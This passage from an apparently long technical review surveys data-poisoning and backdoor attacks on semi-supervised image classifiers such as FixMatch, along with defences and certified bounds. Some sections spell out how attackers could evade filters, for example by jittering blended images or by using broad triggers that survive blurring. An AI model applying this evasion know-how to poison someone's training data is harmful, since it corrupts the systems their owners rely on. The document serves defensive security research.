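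The results on CIFAR-100 are similar. Narcissus succeeded 92.1% of the time with labels and strong augmentation, but 1.1% under FixMatch. The repeating pattern did better without labels, at 91.8% compared with 80.2%. But Shejwalkar and colleagues set the brightness of their pattern separately for different training methods, and ran FixMatch only once on CIFAR-100. The 12-point gap is therefore weak evidence that unlabeled poison is stronger. The failure of Narcissus on both datasets is too large for these limitations to explain.

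In the backdoor experiments, whether a missing label makes poison more or less harmful depends on the poison. Poison that clearly shows the target class and has a durable trigger does about as much harm without labels as with them, and sometimes more, but poison that needs a fixed label to keep it in the target class does much less harm without one.

### Attacks on the few labels

A semi-supervised model also trains on labeled images, and an attacker who can change them has far more influence per image. With 40 labels on CIFAR-10, each labeled image is 2.5% of the labeled set and one of only four examples of its class.

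FixMatch's loss gives a rough measure of this influence because it weights the average loss on labeled images and the average loss on unlabeled images equally. Over many steps, one of 40 labeled images makes up 2.5% of the first average, while Carlini's 50 poisoned images together make up 0.1% of the second. The labeled image therefore has 25 times the weight of all 50 poisoned ones. It also counts from the first step, since the labeled loss has no confidence threshold.

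Experiments on an older family of methods show how much damage a few wrong labels can do. Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, attacked label propagation, which passes labels between examples according to their similarity. (This is a different group from the one that studied federated learning.) For two classes, written as +1 and −1, the method computes a score for every unlabeled example in one step:

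$$\hat y_u=(D_{uu}-S_{uu})^{-1}S_{ul}\,y_l$$

Here y_l contains the given labels, S the similarity between each pair of examples, and D each example's total similarity to the others. The subscripts u and l mark the unlabeled and labeled parts. Each score is a weighted average of the given labels, and its sign determines the class.

Suppose the score of an unlabeled image depends on three labeled ones with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, whose labels are +1, +1 and −1. The score is 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the image goes into the positive class. If the attacker flips the first label, the score becomes −0.6 + 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4, and the image moves to the negative class. Flipping the third label instead would leave the image in the positive class. The attacker therefore looks for the labeled images whose labels, if flipped, would change the class of as many unlabeled images as possible.

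In telling handwritten 1s from 7s with 50 labels, Liu and colleagues needed to flip only two or three labels (the paper gives both numbers) to reduce accuracy from about 98% to chance level, 50%. With 1,000 labels, it took five flips, and a harder text-classification task took about 30. Flipping labels at random did little damage.

In *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers* (2020), Franci, Cordy and colleagues used a faster way to find influential labels. They labeled a quarter of the data, flipped up to 20% of those labels, and trained a separate classifier on both the given and inferred labels. Flipping 20% raised the classifier's error by 16 to 45 percentage points, depending on the task and methods.

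These are availability attacks, so an owner would probably notice them. Neither study tested FixMatch, where a wrong label might have a different effect because the model can learn from the other labels and predict a different class for the mislabeled example. But FixMatch also depends heavily on its labeled examples when there are very few. With one correctly labeled image per class, a poor choice of images was enough to reduce its accuracy to chance.

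### Strength and access

The attacks on labels are so strong partly because Liu et al. and Franci et al. let the attacker see the whole dataset and change any label. Someone who uploads pictures can't do this, and it would take an insider, a dishonest labeler or a break-in to the system that stores the labels. But the attacker doesn't need to know the true classes of the unlabeled examples. When Liu et al. replaced those classes with the model's own predictions, the attack was almost as effective.

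The labeled set is also small enough to recheck. Franci and colleagues found that correcting a third of the flipped labels, starting with the most influential, halved the damage.

Clean-label attacks on labeled data need less access, since an honest labeler supplies the label. But the poisoned picture still has to be among those the owner chooses to label. Suppose the owner picks 40 images at random from a pool of 50,000 that contains 50 poisoned ones. The chance that at least one poisoned image gets a label is

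$$1-(1-0.001)^{40}\approx 3.9\%$$

If an attacker supplies 50 of 50,000 images and 250 are chosen at random for labeling, the chance that at least one of the attacker's images is labeled is about 22%. To have an even chance of getting at least one image into a labeled set of 40, the attacker would have to supply about 860 of the 50,000.

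## Tests of defences

A defence that stops known attacks may still fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs the poison to evade it. Researchers have rarely tested defences against such attackers, and the clearest test was of a defence against poisoned labels, so most results on unlabeled data come from attacks that were not designed to evade the defence.

### Defences built for labeled data

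Filters that check labels, such as Deep k-NN, don't transfer to an unlabeled set, and successful poison misleads them if they use pseudo-labels instead.

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) uses the loss instead. In supervised training, a trigger is easy to learn, so the loss on poisoned images falls unusually fast. ABL picks out the images whose loss falls fastest and trains the model to do badly on them. Shejwalkar and colleagues tried it against their repeating pattern, with FixMatch on CIFAR-10, and the attack's success rate was 88.1% without ABL and 89.3% with it. The loss during training was almost the same for poisoned and clean unlabeled images, which they attribute to strong augmentation. FixMatch's loss probably contributes too, because a low value means only that the model agrees with its own pseudo-label.

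According to *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, semi-supervised models with a backdoor also lack two other signs that defenders use in supervised learning: a separate cluster of poisoned images inside the network and an unusually large margin between the model's output scores.

STRIP checks the inputs to a trained model for triggers. It heavily distorts copies of each input and compares the model's predictions, since a strong trigger keeps producing the target class despite the distortion. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests, it caught more than 90% of the trigger-bearing inputs for FixMatch on SVHN, where the backdoor worked 97% of the time. It failed on the other three combinations of algorithm and dataset they tried, where the backdoor worked 84% to 88% of the time. They conclude that STRIP works only against very strong backdoors, so an attacker may be better off with a slightly weaker one.

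An owner can also try to repair a model after training, using clean labeled images. Fine-tuning continues training on those images. Fine-pruning first removes the parts of the network that clean images don't activate, then fine-tunes the rest. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model and trains the original to match the copy's internal activity. Three studies have tested these repairs on FixMatch models that learned the repeating pattern from CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets.

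| Defence | Shejwalkar and colleagues | *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* | Lee et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% (93.5%) | 93.8% (94.2%) | 97.5% (92.8%) |
| Fine-tuning | 81.5% (92.9%) | 86.5% (90.7%) | 3.6% (92.4%) |
| Fine-pruning | 82.6% (91.7%) | 80.6% (91.5%) | 95.0% (92.7%) |
| NAD | 64.0% (88.4%) | 59.8% (86.5%) | 3.3% (92.3%) |
| ABL | 89.3% (93.2%) | 92.6% (94.4%) | not tested |

NAD did best in Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests, but it reduced accuracy by five points and the attack still succeeded almost two-thirds of the time. On SVHN, NAD lowered the attack's success rate only from 97.1% to 92.1% and reduced accuracy by twelve points. Lee et al. found that both NAD and plain fine-tuning nearly eliminated the same attack.

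The difference probably comes from the clean images. Shejwalkar and colleagues fine-tuned on the labeled set, which had 100 images in this test. Lee et al. used additional clean data amounting to 5% of the labeled data, probably 2,500 images. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) also gave NAD 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 training set, and NAD cut the success rate of BadNets on an ordinary supervised model from 100% to 1.2%. This fits Connor and Emanuele's expectation that repairs after training should work about equally well on supervised and semi-supervised models.

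The number of images can't be the whole explanation. The models in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* had 4,000 labels, and the attack still succeeded 86.5% of the time after fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning reused those 4,000 images, the model had already learned them, so its loss on them would have been close to zero and further training would hardly have changed the weights. New images can change the weights more.

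Labeling 2,500 new images at 20 seconds each takes about 14 hours, far less than checking a million unlabeled ones. For ordinary photographs, this may be the quickest repair available, but it isn't dependable. In Lee et al.'s own tests, the attack on UDA still succeeded 90% of the time on SVHN after NAD was applied. The new images also have to be free of poison. Han et al. cite Zeng et al.'s finding that five defences relying on a clean reference set failed when less than 1% of it was poisoned. None of the three studies in the table tried a trigger designed to survive fine-tuning.

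Carlini also considers a general defence that adds noise to the training updates so that no single example can change the model much. The protection weakens exponentially as the number of poisoned images grows, and he expects it to help only against fewer than three to five. The defence also reduced accuracy from 95% to 44% in Huang and colleagues' supervised tests with BadNets on CIFAR-10.

### Carlini's filters for blended images

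Carlini designed his own filters against the attack on single inputs. If one treats each image as a point whose coordinates are its pixel values, all pixel-by-pixel blends of the same two pictures lie on a straight line. Three ordinary photographs almost never do, so a program can sample images at random and test whether any three are in line. On a graphics processor, this test found the poison in under ten minutes. It can't detect the blends that Carlini made with a generative network.

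A more general filter, also used to cluster malware, groups images by their pixel distance, merging the closest groups first. The blends resemble one another so closely that they end up in one group. Carlini deleted the largest group, which stopped the attack completely.

He doesn't expect this to last. An attacker could shift each blend by a pixel or two or change its colours slightly. This would increase the pixel distances, but a model trained with augmentation would still treat the blends as neighbours. An attacker could presumably also upload a larger group of harmless near-duplicates, so that the filter deletes those instead.

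Carlini's other filter compares how the model's predictions for the images change during training, not the images themselves. Many other images together influence an ordinary unlabeled image's pseudo-label, but a poisoned blend's depends mostly on the blends next to it. The model's predictions for a poisoned blend therefore follow its predictions for the neighbouring blends with a short delay.

To measure this, the program saves the model's prediction for every unlabeled image after each of K epochs. For image u_i, it then makes a list μ_i of the changes from each epoch to the next, followed by the last prediction in the period. The influence of image u_i on image u_j is

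$$\text{Influence}(u_i,u_j)=\big\lVert \mu_i^{(0,\,K-2)}-\mu_j^{(1,\,K-1)}\big\rVert_2^2$$

The numbers in brackets are the first and last epochs of each list. The list for u_j starts one epoch later, so the formula tests whether the values for u_j match those for u_i one epoch earlier. A small result means strong influence, despite the name.

Suppose there are four epochs, and consider only the probability of "bird". It is 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 for one blend, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for the next. The first blend's list contains two changes of 0.4 and a last prediction of 0.9. The second blend's list starts one epoch later and has the same values, so the sum of squared differences is 0. For an unrelated photograph with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, the later list is −0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Comparing this with the first blend's list gives 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.54.

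The program scores each image by averaging its five smallest results, though any number from two to ten works about as well. In a FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels and a poison rate of 0.2%, clean images had a mean score of about 0.02. Every poisoned image scored below 0.0002, with a mean of 0.00003. The filter separated the two groups perfectly in this and every other successful attack that Carlini examined, against FixMatch and MixMatch on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. When an attack had failed, the filter still found all the poisoned images but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones, or about 50 on CIFAR-10. Deleting those had no significant effect on accuracy.

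The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of other images, and the model's predictions on near-duplicates naturally change together. A scraped dataset may contain many more near-duplicates than CIFAR-10 does. Deleting them would do little harm, but they would add many flagged images to review by hand.

The main drawback is that the owner has to train twice, once to find the poison and again after removing it. For FixMatch on CIFAR-10, this takes 40 hours on Carlini's hardware instead of 20. Comparing every pair of images also takes much longer as the collection grows. There are 2.5 billion ordered pairs for 50,000 images and a trillion for a million, so a large collection would need a faster way to find close matches.

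None of the three studies that tested defences against the repeating pattern included this filter, so its value against backdoors is unknown. It may miss the poisoned images. A poisoned picture of a real dog gets the pseudo-label "dog" because it resembles many other dogs, so its predictions may move with those of ordinary images. But Connor and Emanuele saw nearly all their poisoned images settle on the target class within a short stretch of training, and they suggest that defenders could use such shifts in the pseudo-labels. Carlini's formula might still miss a shift in which all the images change in the same epoch, because it compares each change with one an epoch later.

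### Blurring, exclusion and mixing

*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* proposes Backdoor Invalidator, a defence against backdoors. It makes three changes to how the model trains on all the images, rather than trying to find the poisoned ones.

It starts by blurring the images, replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. This weakens fine patterns such as the repeating trigger.

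During the first stage of training, the model also learns which classes an unlabeled image does not belong to, instead of a single pseudo-label. If the model gives an image a 90% probability of "dog" and 5% of "cat", the program marks it "not cat" with a chance proportional to 95% and "not dog" with a chance proportional to 10%. The paper argues that a model can easily connect a trigger with one class but has more trouble connecting it with the exclusion of all the others.

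In the second stage, the program uses ordinary pseudo-labels again, but it also mixes unlabeled images with labeled ones. The labeled image always makes up at least half of the mixture. For example, the program might combine 30% of a dog image containing a trigger with 70% of a horse image, and label the result 70% "horse" and 30% "dog". The trigger then appears with many classes, so it doesn't predict any one of them well.

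The paper reports that the defence lowers the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 1.8%. These averages evidently cover only the repeating pattern and the frequency trigger, since the other attacks tested succeeded at most 36% of the time without a defence. The success rate of the repeating pattern against FixMatch on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.8% to 2.5%, and accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. On CIFAR-100, the success rate fell from 91.8% to 3.2%, but accuracy fell from 71.1% to 65.4%.

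The next table shows what each part did against the repeating pattern. It gives the attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Parts used with FixMatch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% (94.2%) | 91.8% (71.1%) |
| Blurring | 8.9% (92.6%) | 11.2% (59.4%) |
| Exclusion | 1.2% (86.4%) | 0.2% (53.1%) |
| Mixing | 26.7% (93.9%) | 53.8% (70.4%) |
| Blurring and exclusion | 0.4% (84.1%) | 0.3% (51.3%) |
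| Blurring and mixing | 5.7% (93.1%) | 12.4% (65.9%) |
| All three | 2.5% (93.4%) | 3.2% (65.4%) |

Of the three defences, exclusion gives the strongest protection but lowers accuracy the most, and mixing recovers much of that accuracy. Blurring alone lowers accuracy by twelve points on CIFAR-100 but not at all on STL-10, whose larger images lose less of their content to a blur of a few pixels. Blurring may therefore reduce accuracy less on high-resolution photographs than the CIFAR-100 results suggest.

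Lee et al. also change the images before training. Their defence, UPure, adds random noise to the highest-frequency components of each unlabeled image. It needs no clean reference data or extra training run.

UPure reduced the success rate of the repeating-pattern attack on CIFAR-10 to zero for UDA, FixMatch and FlexMatch, and to 0.2% for MixMatch. For ReMixMatch, 29.6% of attacks still succeeded. Lee et al. suspect this is because of how ReMixMatch keeps the classes in proportion. UPure also lowered accuracy by less than two points for FixMatch on CIFAR-10, by five for MixMatch, and by eleven for ReMixMatch on CIFAR-100.

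It is not obvious why UPure works so well. Judging by the image quality that Lee et al. report, its noise changes a pixel by only about 1.4 brightness levels on average. The repeating pattern in Shejwalkar and colleagues' FixMatch tests changed pixels by up to 20 levels, so most of the pattern should remain after the noise is added. Because the noise appears in every unlabeled image, it may teach the model to ignore fine patterns in general.

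Lee et al. also tested DePuD, an earlier defence for semi-supervised learning that tries to erase poisoned features from images before training. With FixMatch, DePuD lowered the attack's success rate to below 1% on SVHN, STL-10 and CIFAR-100, but left it at 94.6% on CIFAR-10.

### Triggers without fine detail

Backdoor Invalidator's blur and UPure both rest on the observation that the successful triggers resemble fine noise. An attacker who knows this can choose a broader pattern. A Gaussian blur multiplies the strength of a regular ripple by

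$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2}$$

Here p is the distance in pixels from one crest of the ripple to the next, and σ is the width of the blur. If σ is one pixel, a ripple that repeats every 2 pixels keeps less than 1% of its strength. A ripple that repeats every 4 pixels keeps 29%, one that repeats every 8 pixels keeps 73%, and one that repeats every 16 pixels, or twice across a CIFAR-10 image, keeps 93%. A wider blur would weaken this last ripple more but would also remove more of the picture. UPure wouldn't change a ripple this broad at all, because it leaves the broad waves alone to protect the content of the image.

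Blurring would therefore probably fail against a trigger without fine detail. Such triggers can work in semi-supervised learning. Connor and Emanuele's single square patch reached a success rate of 94.5%, and a blur softens the edges of a solid square but leaves its middle intact. However, a trigger of this kind would be easier to see.

Backdoor Invalidator might still hold against a broad trigger, because exclusion and mixing don't depend on how fine the trigger is. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* leaves this open because it doesn't test exclusion and mixing without blurring, which is roughly what would remain against such a trigger. Exclusion alone was very effective against the attack, but it left accuracy at 86.4% instead of 94.2%, a drop an owner would hesitate to accept. Mixing restores the accuracy, but when all three parts were in use, it also raised the attack's success rate from 0.4%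 to 2.5%. Without blurring, the increase could be larger.

The paper proves that, under its assumptions, learning by exclusion leads to the same ideal classifier as learning from ordinary labels. If those assumptions hold, exclusion may protect a model mainly by making it learn the trigger more slowly, and longer training could undo some of the protection.

### Stripping suspect labels

Some defences for labeled data turn part of it into unlabeled data. Huang and colleagues train a model on a possibly poisoned labeled set in three stages:

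1. They remove all the labels and train the network to represent images through self-supervised learning.
2. They freeze that part of the network, train a simple classifier on top with the given labels, and rank the images by their loss.
3. They keep the labels of the half with the lowest loss, strip the labels from the other half, and train the whole model with MixMatch.

This defence works well against dirty-label poison. After the first stage, an image of a cat with a trigger lies near other cat images. Its label, "dog", then gives it a high loss, so the defence removes the label. MixMatch will probably label it "cat", and the trigger becomes associated with cats. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of BadNets fell from 100% to 1%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.4%. All the attacks in the main results ended below 2%. The defence also prevented a backdoor when the attacker had poisoned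 20% of the data. Besides losing some accuracy, the owner has to run three stages of training instead of one.

The design assumes that poison is harmless once its label is removed. That is reasonable for an image of a cat labeled "dog", but not for a correctly labeled image of a dog with a trigger added. Because the label fits the content, the image's loss may be low enough for it to stay in the labeled half. If its label is removed, MixMatch will probably assign it "dog" again. Shejwalkar and colleagues' repeating pattern later relied on MixMatch labeling triggered images this way, and reached a success rate of 96.8% against it.

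Huang and colleagues tested their defence against one clean-label attack, and the attack's success rate fell from 99% to below 1%. But the attack's trigger was a small patch, which strong augmentation in the defence's first stage can destroy. When they replaced that stage with ordinary supervised training, the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time. A harder test would use a trigger that survives strong augmentation, such as the frequency trigger that other researchers designed for attacks on self-supervised learning.

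The 25,000 labels that remain on CIFAR-10 may not help much either, since Connor and Emanuele's attack still worked when the victim had 40,000. *DLP* (2024) strips nearly the whole training set of labels, keeping only a tiny number of high-confidence ones, and uses semi-supervised learning to recover the lost accuracy. Such a defence protects the model from wrong labels but makes it vulnerable to clean-label triggers.

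### Cleaning from a few verified examples

SAGE, a method by Han and colleagues, uses a few confirmed poisoned examples to find the rest. In its default test on CIFAR-10, the defender has 20 images verified as clean, two from each class, and two verified as poisoned.

SAGE first trains a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to give similar images similar representations. For every other image i in the collection, it then computes a weighted share of poison among the verified images:

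$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here s_ij is the similarity between image i and verified image j, g_j is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and τ sets how strongly the closest matches count. SAGE deletes the image if the result is at least 0.5. If there are ten times as many clean verified images as poisoned ones, and τ is 13, roughly the value the network learned in one of the paper's tests, SAGE deletes an image only if its similarity to the poisoned images exceeds its similarity to the clean ones by at least ln(10)/13, or about 0.18.

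Against three clean-label attacks on single inputs, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and reduced the attacks' success rate to 5% or less. It deleted up to 2% of the training set, and between a third and half of the deleted images were clean. Accuracy fell by up to five points. Preparing the network takes about half an hour, and checking 50,000 images then takes four minutes.

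The results for backdoors were weaker. Narcissus's success rate fell from 91% to 13%, but three other clean-label backdoors still succeeded 27%, 34% and 46% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only half of the poison in an attack on single inputs, though this cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

Han and colleagues tested only supervised models, but SAGE doesn't use the labels of the images it checks, so an owner could apply it unchanged to an unlabeled set. Obtaining the two confirmed poisoned images that SAGE needs is harder. Suppose the poison rate is 0.1%, and reviewers recognise 14% of natural-looking poison, as Zeng and colleagues' annotators did. They would have to view about 14,000 images to catch two poisoned ones, which would take 20 hours at five seconds each. They would also flag about 1,300 clean images, and someone would have to separate the two poisoned images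 from those. SAGE is therefore more useful after an incident, when investigators already have some of the poison, than as a routine check.

The balance of clean examples across classes also matters. Given two from each class, SAGE wrongly deleted about 200 images in one set of tests. When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples without regard to class, SAGE wrongly deleted 1,500 to 2,200.

Other recent filters do not need examples already confirmed as poisoned. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) tests one on recordings of spoken commands. The filter typically removed more than 97% of the poison and at most 8% of the clean recordings, but did less well against larger triggers. It targets dirty-label poison, so the results provide little evidence about recordings without labels. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models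 Robustness* (2026) describes filtering by distance, which relies on poisoned examples lying farther out within the target class than clean ones. In an unlabeled set, the defender would first have to guess which examples belong to that class, and a poisoned dog image that looks like other dog images might not lie far out.

### Warning signs during training

*C-Score* proposes measurements that warn an owner when training on unlabeled data is going wrong. One of them, the class concentration index, measures how unevenly the model spreads its predictions over the classes:

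$$\text{CCI}=\sum_{c=1}^{K}\bar p_c\,\ln(K\,\bar p_c)$$

K is now the number of classes, and p̄_c is the average probability that the model gives to class c over a batch of unlabeled images. The index is 0 when all classes are equally common in the predictions.

The researchers added ordinary images from other datasets to the unlabeled part of CIFAR-10. When half of the unlabeled images were house numbers from SVHN, FixMatch's average accuracy fell only from 71.3% to 70.5%, but the index rose from 0.14 to 0.55 because the model assigned many of the extra images to a few classes. Clean accuracy can therefore stay nearly the same even when the unlabeled data has a serious problem.

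Poisoning would be much harder to detect than the contamination in these tests, which ranged from 10% to 50%. Carlini's attack needs only about 50 images in 50,000 (0.1%). If all 50 moved into one class, its share of the predictions would rise from 10% to 10.1%, and the index would rise by about 0.000006, while the index's standard deviation between clean FixMatch runs was 0.08. Clean-label backdoors would be harder still to detect this way, because the model assigns their images to the correct class. *C-Score* also measures the model's confidence, representations and weight updates, but these measurements are averages over batches or classes too, so a few dozen poisoned images would probably have little effect on them.

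### Attackers who know the defence

Huang and colleagues tested their label-stripping defence against an attacker who knew of it. The defence relies on poisoned images lying among ordinary images of their own class after self-supervised training, so the attacker looked for a trigger t that would give them a cluster of their own:

$$\min_t\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x} d\big(g(G(x;t)),\,\bar g'\big)\;-\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} d\big(\bar g',\,\bar g_i\big)$$

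In this formula, G adds the trigger to each of M images, g is the attacker's own self-supervised network, and d is the distance between two representations. The centre of the poisoned images is ḡ′, and the centre of clean class i is ḡ_i. The first term pulls the poisoned images together, and the second pushes them away from all K classes.

The attacker had the entire clean dataset and could alter every pixel of the poisoned images. The trigger worked 99.7% of the time without the defence and 1.0% of the time with it. Huang and colleagues think the trigger failed because it suited the attacker's network, while the defender's network started from different random weights. An attacker who optimised the trigger over many networks might do better. The attacker in this test also never tried the simpler approach of putting a durable trigger on images that already belong to the target class.

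Carlini expects future attacks to defeat his training-dynamics filter, but he didn't try to build one. The filter may be harder to evade than those that compare pixels, because it detects how the predictions for each blend follow those for its neighbours, and without that link the label would not spread along the series. An attacker might try to make each blend depend on many ordinary images as well as its neighbours, though that could also pull the blends back toward their correct labels. Switching to a backdoor would avoid the dependence on a series.

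Han and colleagues suggest an attack on SAGE but did not test it. SAGE assumes that the verified poison resembles the rest, so an attacker could try to evade it by making the poisoned images more varied. Keeping the verified images secret would not prevent this. Feng and Li's backdoor is already somewhat varied, because it gives every image a different pattern. Han and colleagues expect more varied poison to be less effective per image, but nobody has measured how much less.

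## What can be proved

Tests can show that a defence stopped the attacks someone tried, but a proof could cover every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet. An owner who trains only on the labeled set is trivially safe from poisoning of the unlabeled data. But with 250 labels on CIFAR-10, that model reaches about 61% accuracy, compared with 95% for FixMatch. To be useful, a proof must limit what an attacker can do to a training method that keeps some of that 34-point gain.

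### Why the feedback loop is hard to analyse

Because FixMatch trains on its own predictions, adding one image can change the pseudo-label of a second, which then changes a third. The combined effect of 50 poisoned images is therefore not the sum of their individual effects.

This is why Carlini could not calculate the best spacing for his blends. He also tried and failed to compute the largest distance from an image at which training on that image still raises the model's confidence. His step-by-step searches often got stuck on arrangements that needed more images than even spacing did.

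A formula gives the exact number of fakes an attacker needs to poison a face-recognition template that averages stored pictures. Researchers have also derived near-optimal attacks on some clustering methods. These systems are simpler than FixMatch, and nobody has a comparable formula for the million weight updates in its training.

Some theory combines unlabeled data with an attacker, but under a different threat model. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) proves that unlabeled data can greatly reduce the number of labels needed to train a model that withstands altered inputs. The attacker in this setting acts only after training, so the unlabeled examples are not poisoned.

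### A learner that may decline to answer

If an attacker can choose the unlabeled examples freely, a proof must either assume some structure in the data or let the learner decline to answer, according to *Learning When to Stop* (2026). Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) take the second option in *Beyond Perturbations*. Their labeled examples all come from one source and have correct labels. The unlabeled examples are the ones the learner has to classify, and an attacker who knows everything about the learner may replace any of them.

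Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the correct answer is "yes" inside one unknown interval and "no" outside it. The labeled examples are "no" at 1, 2, 8 and 9, and "yes" at 4, 5 and 6. The interval must begin somewhere between 2 and 4 and end somewhere between 6 and 8. A learner that refuses to answer for numbers in those two gaps makes no errors, whatever the attacker submits. But the attacker can make it refuse a thousand times by submitting the number 3 that many times.

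Now suppose every labeled example is a "no". The interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring examples. The learner can refuse to answer in every gap that holds more than ten unlabeled numbers and answer "no" everywhere else. Since the interval fits inside a single gap, the learner makes at most ten errors. Here it needs the unlabeled numbers to identify the gaps where it could make many errors.

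The general algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. It picks a rule h that fits all the labeled examples.
2. It looks for another rule of the same type that also fits all the labeled examples but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the unlabeled ones.
3. If it finds one, it refuses every input on which the two rules disagree, and then searches again among the remaining inputs.
4. It stops when it finds no such rule.

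The proof assumes that the true rule is among the rules being searched. The true rule fits all the labeled examples, so if h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the unlabeled inputs, the search would find a rule that disagrees with h and would continue. Rejectron also never refuses a labeled example, so it should seldom refuse new examples from the same source.

With n labeled and n unlabeled examples, the errors and the refusals of ordinary examples each stay below

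$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of rule is. It is the largest number of points that such rules can label in every possible way, and for intervals it is 2. With δ at 1%, the bound for intervals is 41% with 250 labels, 7.6% with 10,000 and 0.9% with a million. If the attacker replaces 20% of the inputs, the learner may refuse those as well, so total refusals with 10,000 labels could reach 27.6%.

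Without an attacker, the error shrinks much faster, roughly in proportion to d/n instead of its square root. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some types of rule, no learner facing an attacker can avoid the slower rate. If even the best rule is wrong on a small share of examples, the unavoidable total of errors and refusals can be on the order of the square root of that share, so 1% noise could lead to a total of something like 10%.

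Later work has mostly made the computation faster. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives efficient algorithms for several basic types of rule, including straight-line boundaries, and *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives another for a broad family of rules. The original bound is still far from covering neural networks. The network in Carlini's experiments has 1.4 million weights. If we take that number as a rough stand-in for its VC dimension, the formula gives no guarantee unless the owner has at least about 76 million labeled images.

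The setting also differs from semi-supervised learning in how it uses unlabeled data. FixMatch uses unlabeled images to become more accurate on later inputs. Rejectron chooses its rule from the labeled examples alone and uses the unlabeled ones only to decide when to refuse. Poisoned unlabeled data therefore can't change the rule's answer to any input, but the model's owner also gives up the accuracy that unlabeled data was supposed to add. The theorem protects against strange inputs when a model is trained on labeled data, but it doesn't make training on pseudo-labels safe.

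### Voting over separate parts of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the attacker's influence by splitting the training data into k parts. A fixed function of each labeled image's content assigns it to one part. The owner trains one model on each part, and the models vote on every new input. An added image goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

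Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph of a truck, with 31 for "truck", 12 for "bird" and 7 for other classes. If nine poisoned images each turn a "truck" vote into a "bird" vote, "truck" still wins by 22 to 21. A tenth could reverse the result. The prediction is therefore certified against nine added images, whatever they contain. In general, the certified number is half the winner's lead, rounded down, with an adjustment for ties. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate also covers backdoor attacks, provided that the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data.

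Levine and Feizi also designed a semi-supervised version. Each model gets all the images without labels, plus the labels from its own part. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. "Tolerated" means the number of changes that at least half of the test images can withstand and still be classified correctly.

| Models | Accuracy, separate data | Added or removed images tolerated | Accuracy, shared unlabeled images | Changed labels tolerated |
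|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | none | 89.0% | 392 |

The semi-supervised version's certificate covers only changed labels, although this version looks much stronger. Every model learns from the same unlabeled images, so one poisoned image could influence all 1,000 votes. The division into parts also relies on clean images, because the program sorts them and deals them out in turn. A single added image would shift every image after it into a different part. Levine and Feizi state that they treat the unlabeled data as trustworthy, and *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) makes the same assumption. Unlabeled-only poisoning is the reverse case, with clean labels and untrusted images.

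*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends voting to graph networks, which classify items connected by links, such as articles that cite one another. Splitting the few labels among 80 models cut accuracy on one collection of articles from about 79% to about 40%. Letting each model produce its own pseudo-labels usually restored it to 70–80%. This doesn't weaken the certificate, because a wrong pseudo-label affects only the model that produced it and so can still change only one vote.

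Their certificate covers changed labels and added or deleted links, including links between two unlabeled articles, so it covers one form of unlabeled-only poisoning. It doesn't cover new articles or changes to an article's content, which are the closest equivalents of uploading or altering an image.

Their general theorem, however, allows any division between trusted and untrusted data. An owner could give every model the whole labeled set and divide the unlabeled images among them. One poisoned image would then change at most one vote. Neither team tested this, and a short calculation suggests why it would be costly. If the attacker adds a share r of N unlabeled images, the winner needs a lead of at least 2rN votes, so there must be at least that many models. The average number of unlabeled images per model is then at most

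$$\frac{N}{2rN}=\frac{1}{2r}$$

At a poison rate of 0.1%, each model could have at most 500 images, however large the whole collection is, and even then all the models would have to agree. FixMatch would probably gain little from so few unlabeled images, and on CIFAR-10 the owner would have to train at least 100 models at 20 hours each. At a rate of 0.01%, each model could have up to 5,000 images, which makes the idea more plausible against weak attackers.

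### A certificate for altered unlabeled data

An earlier certificate from an overlapping team applies directly to poisoned unlabeled data. In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) study graph networks in which each item's content is a list of numbers. The labeled items are clean, but an attacker can change the lists of some unlabeled items by a small, bounded amount.

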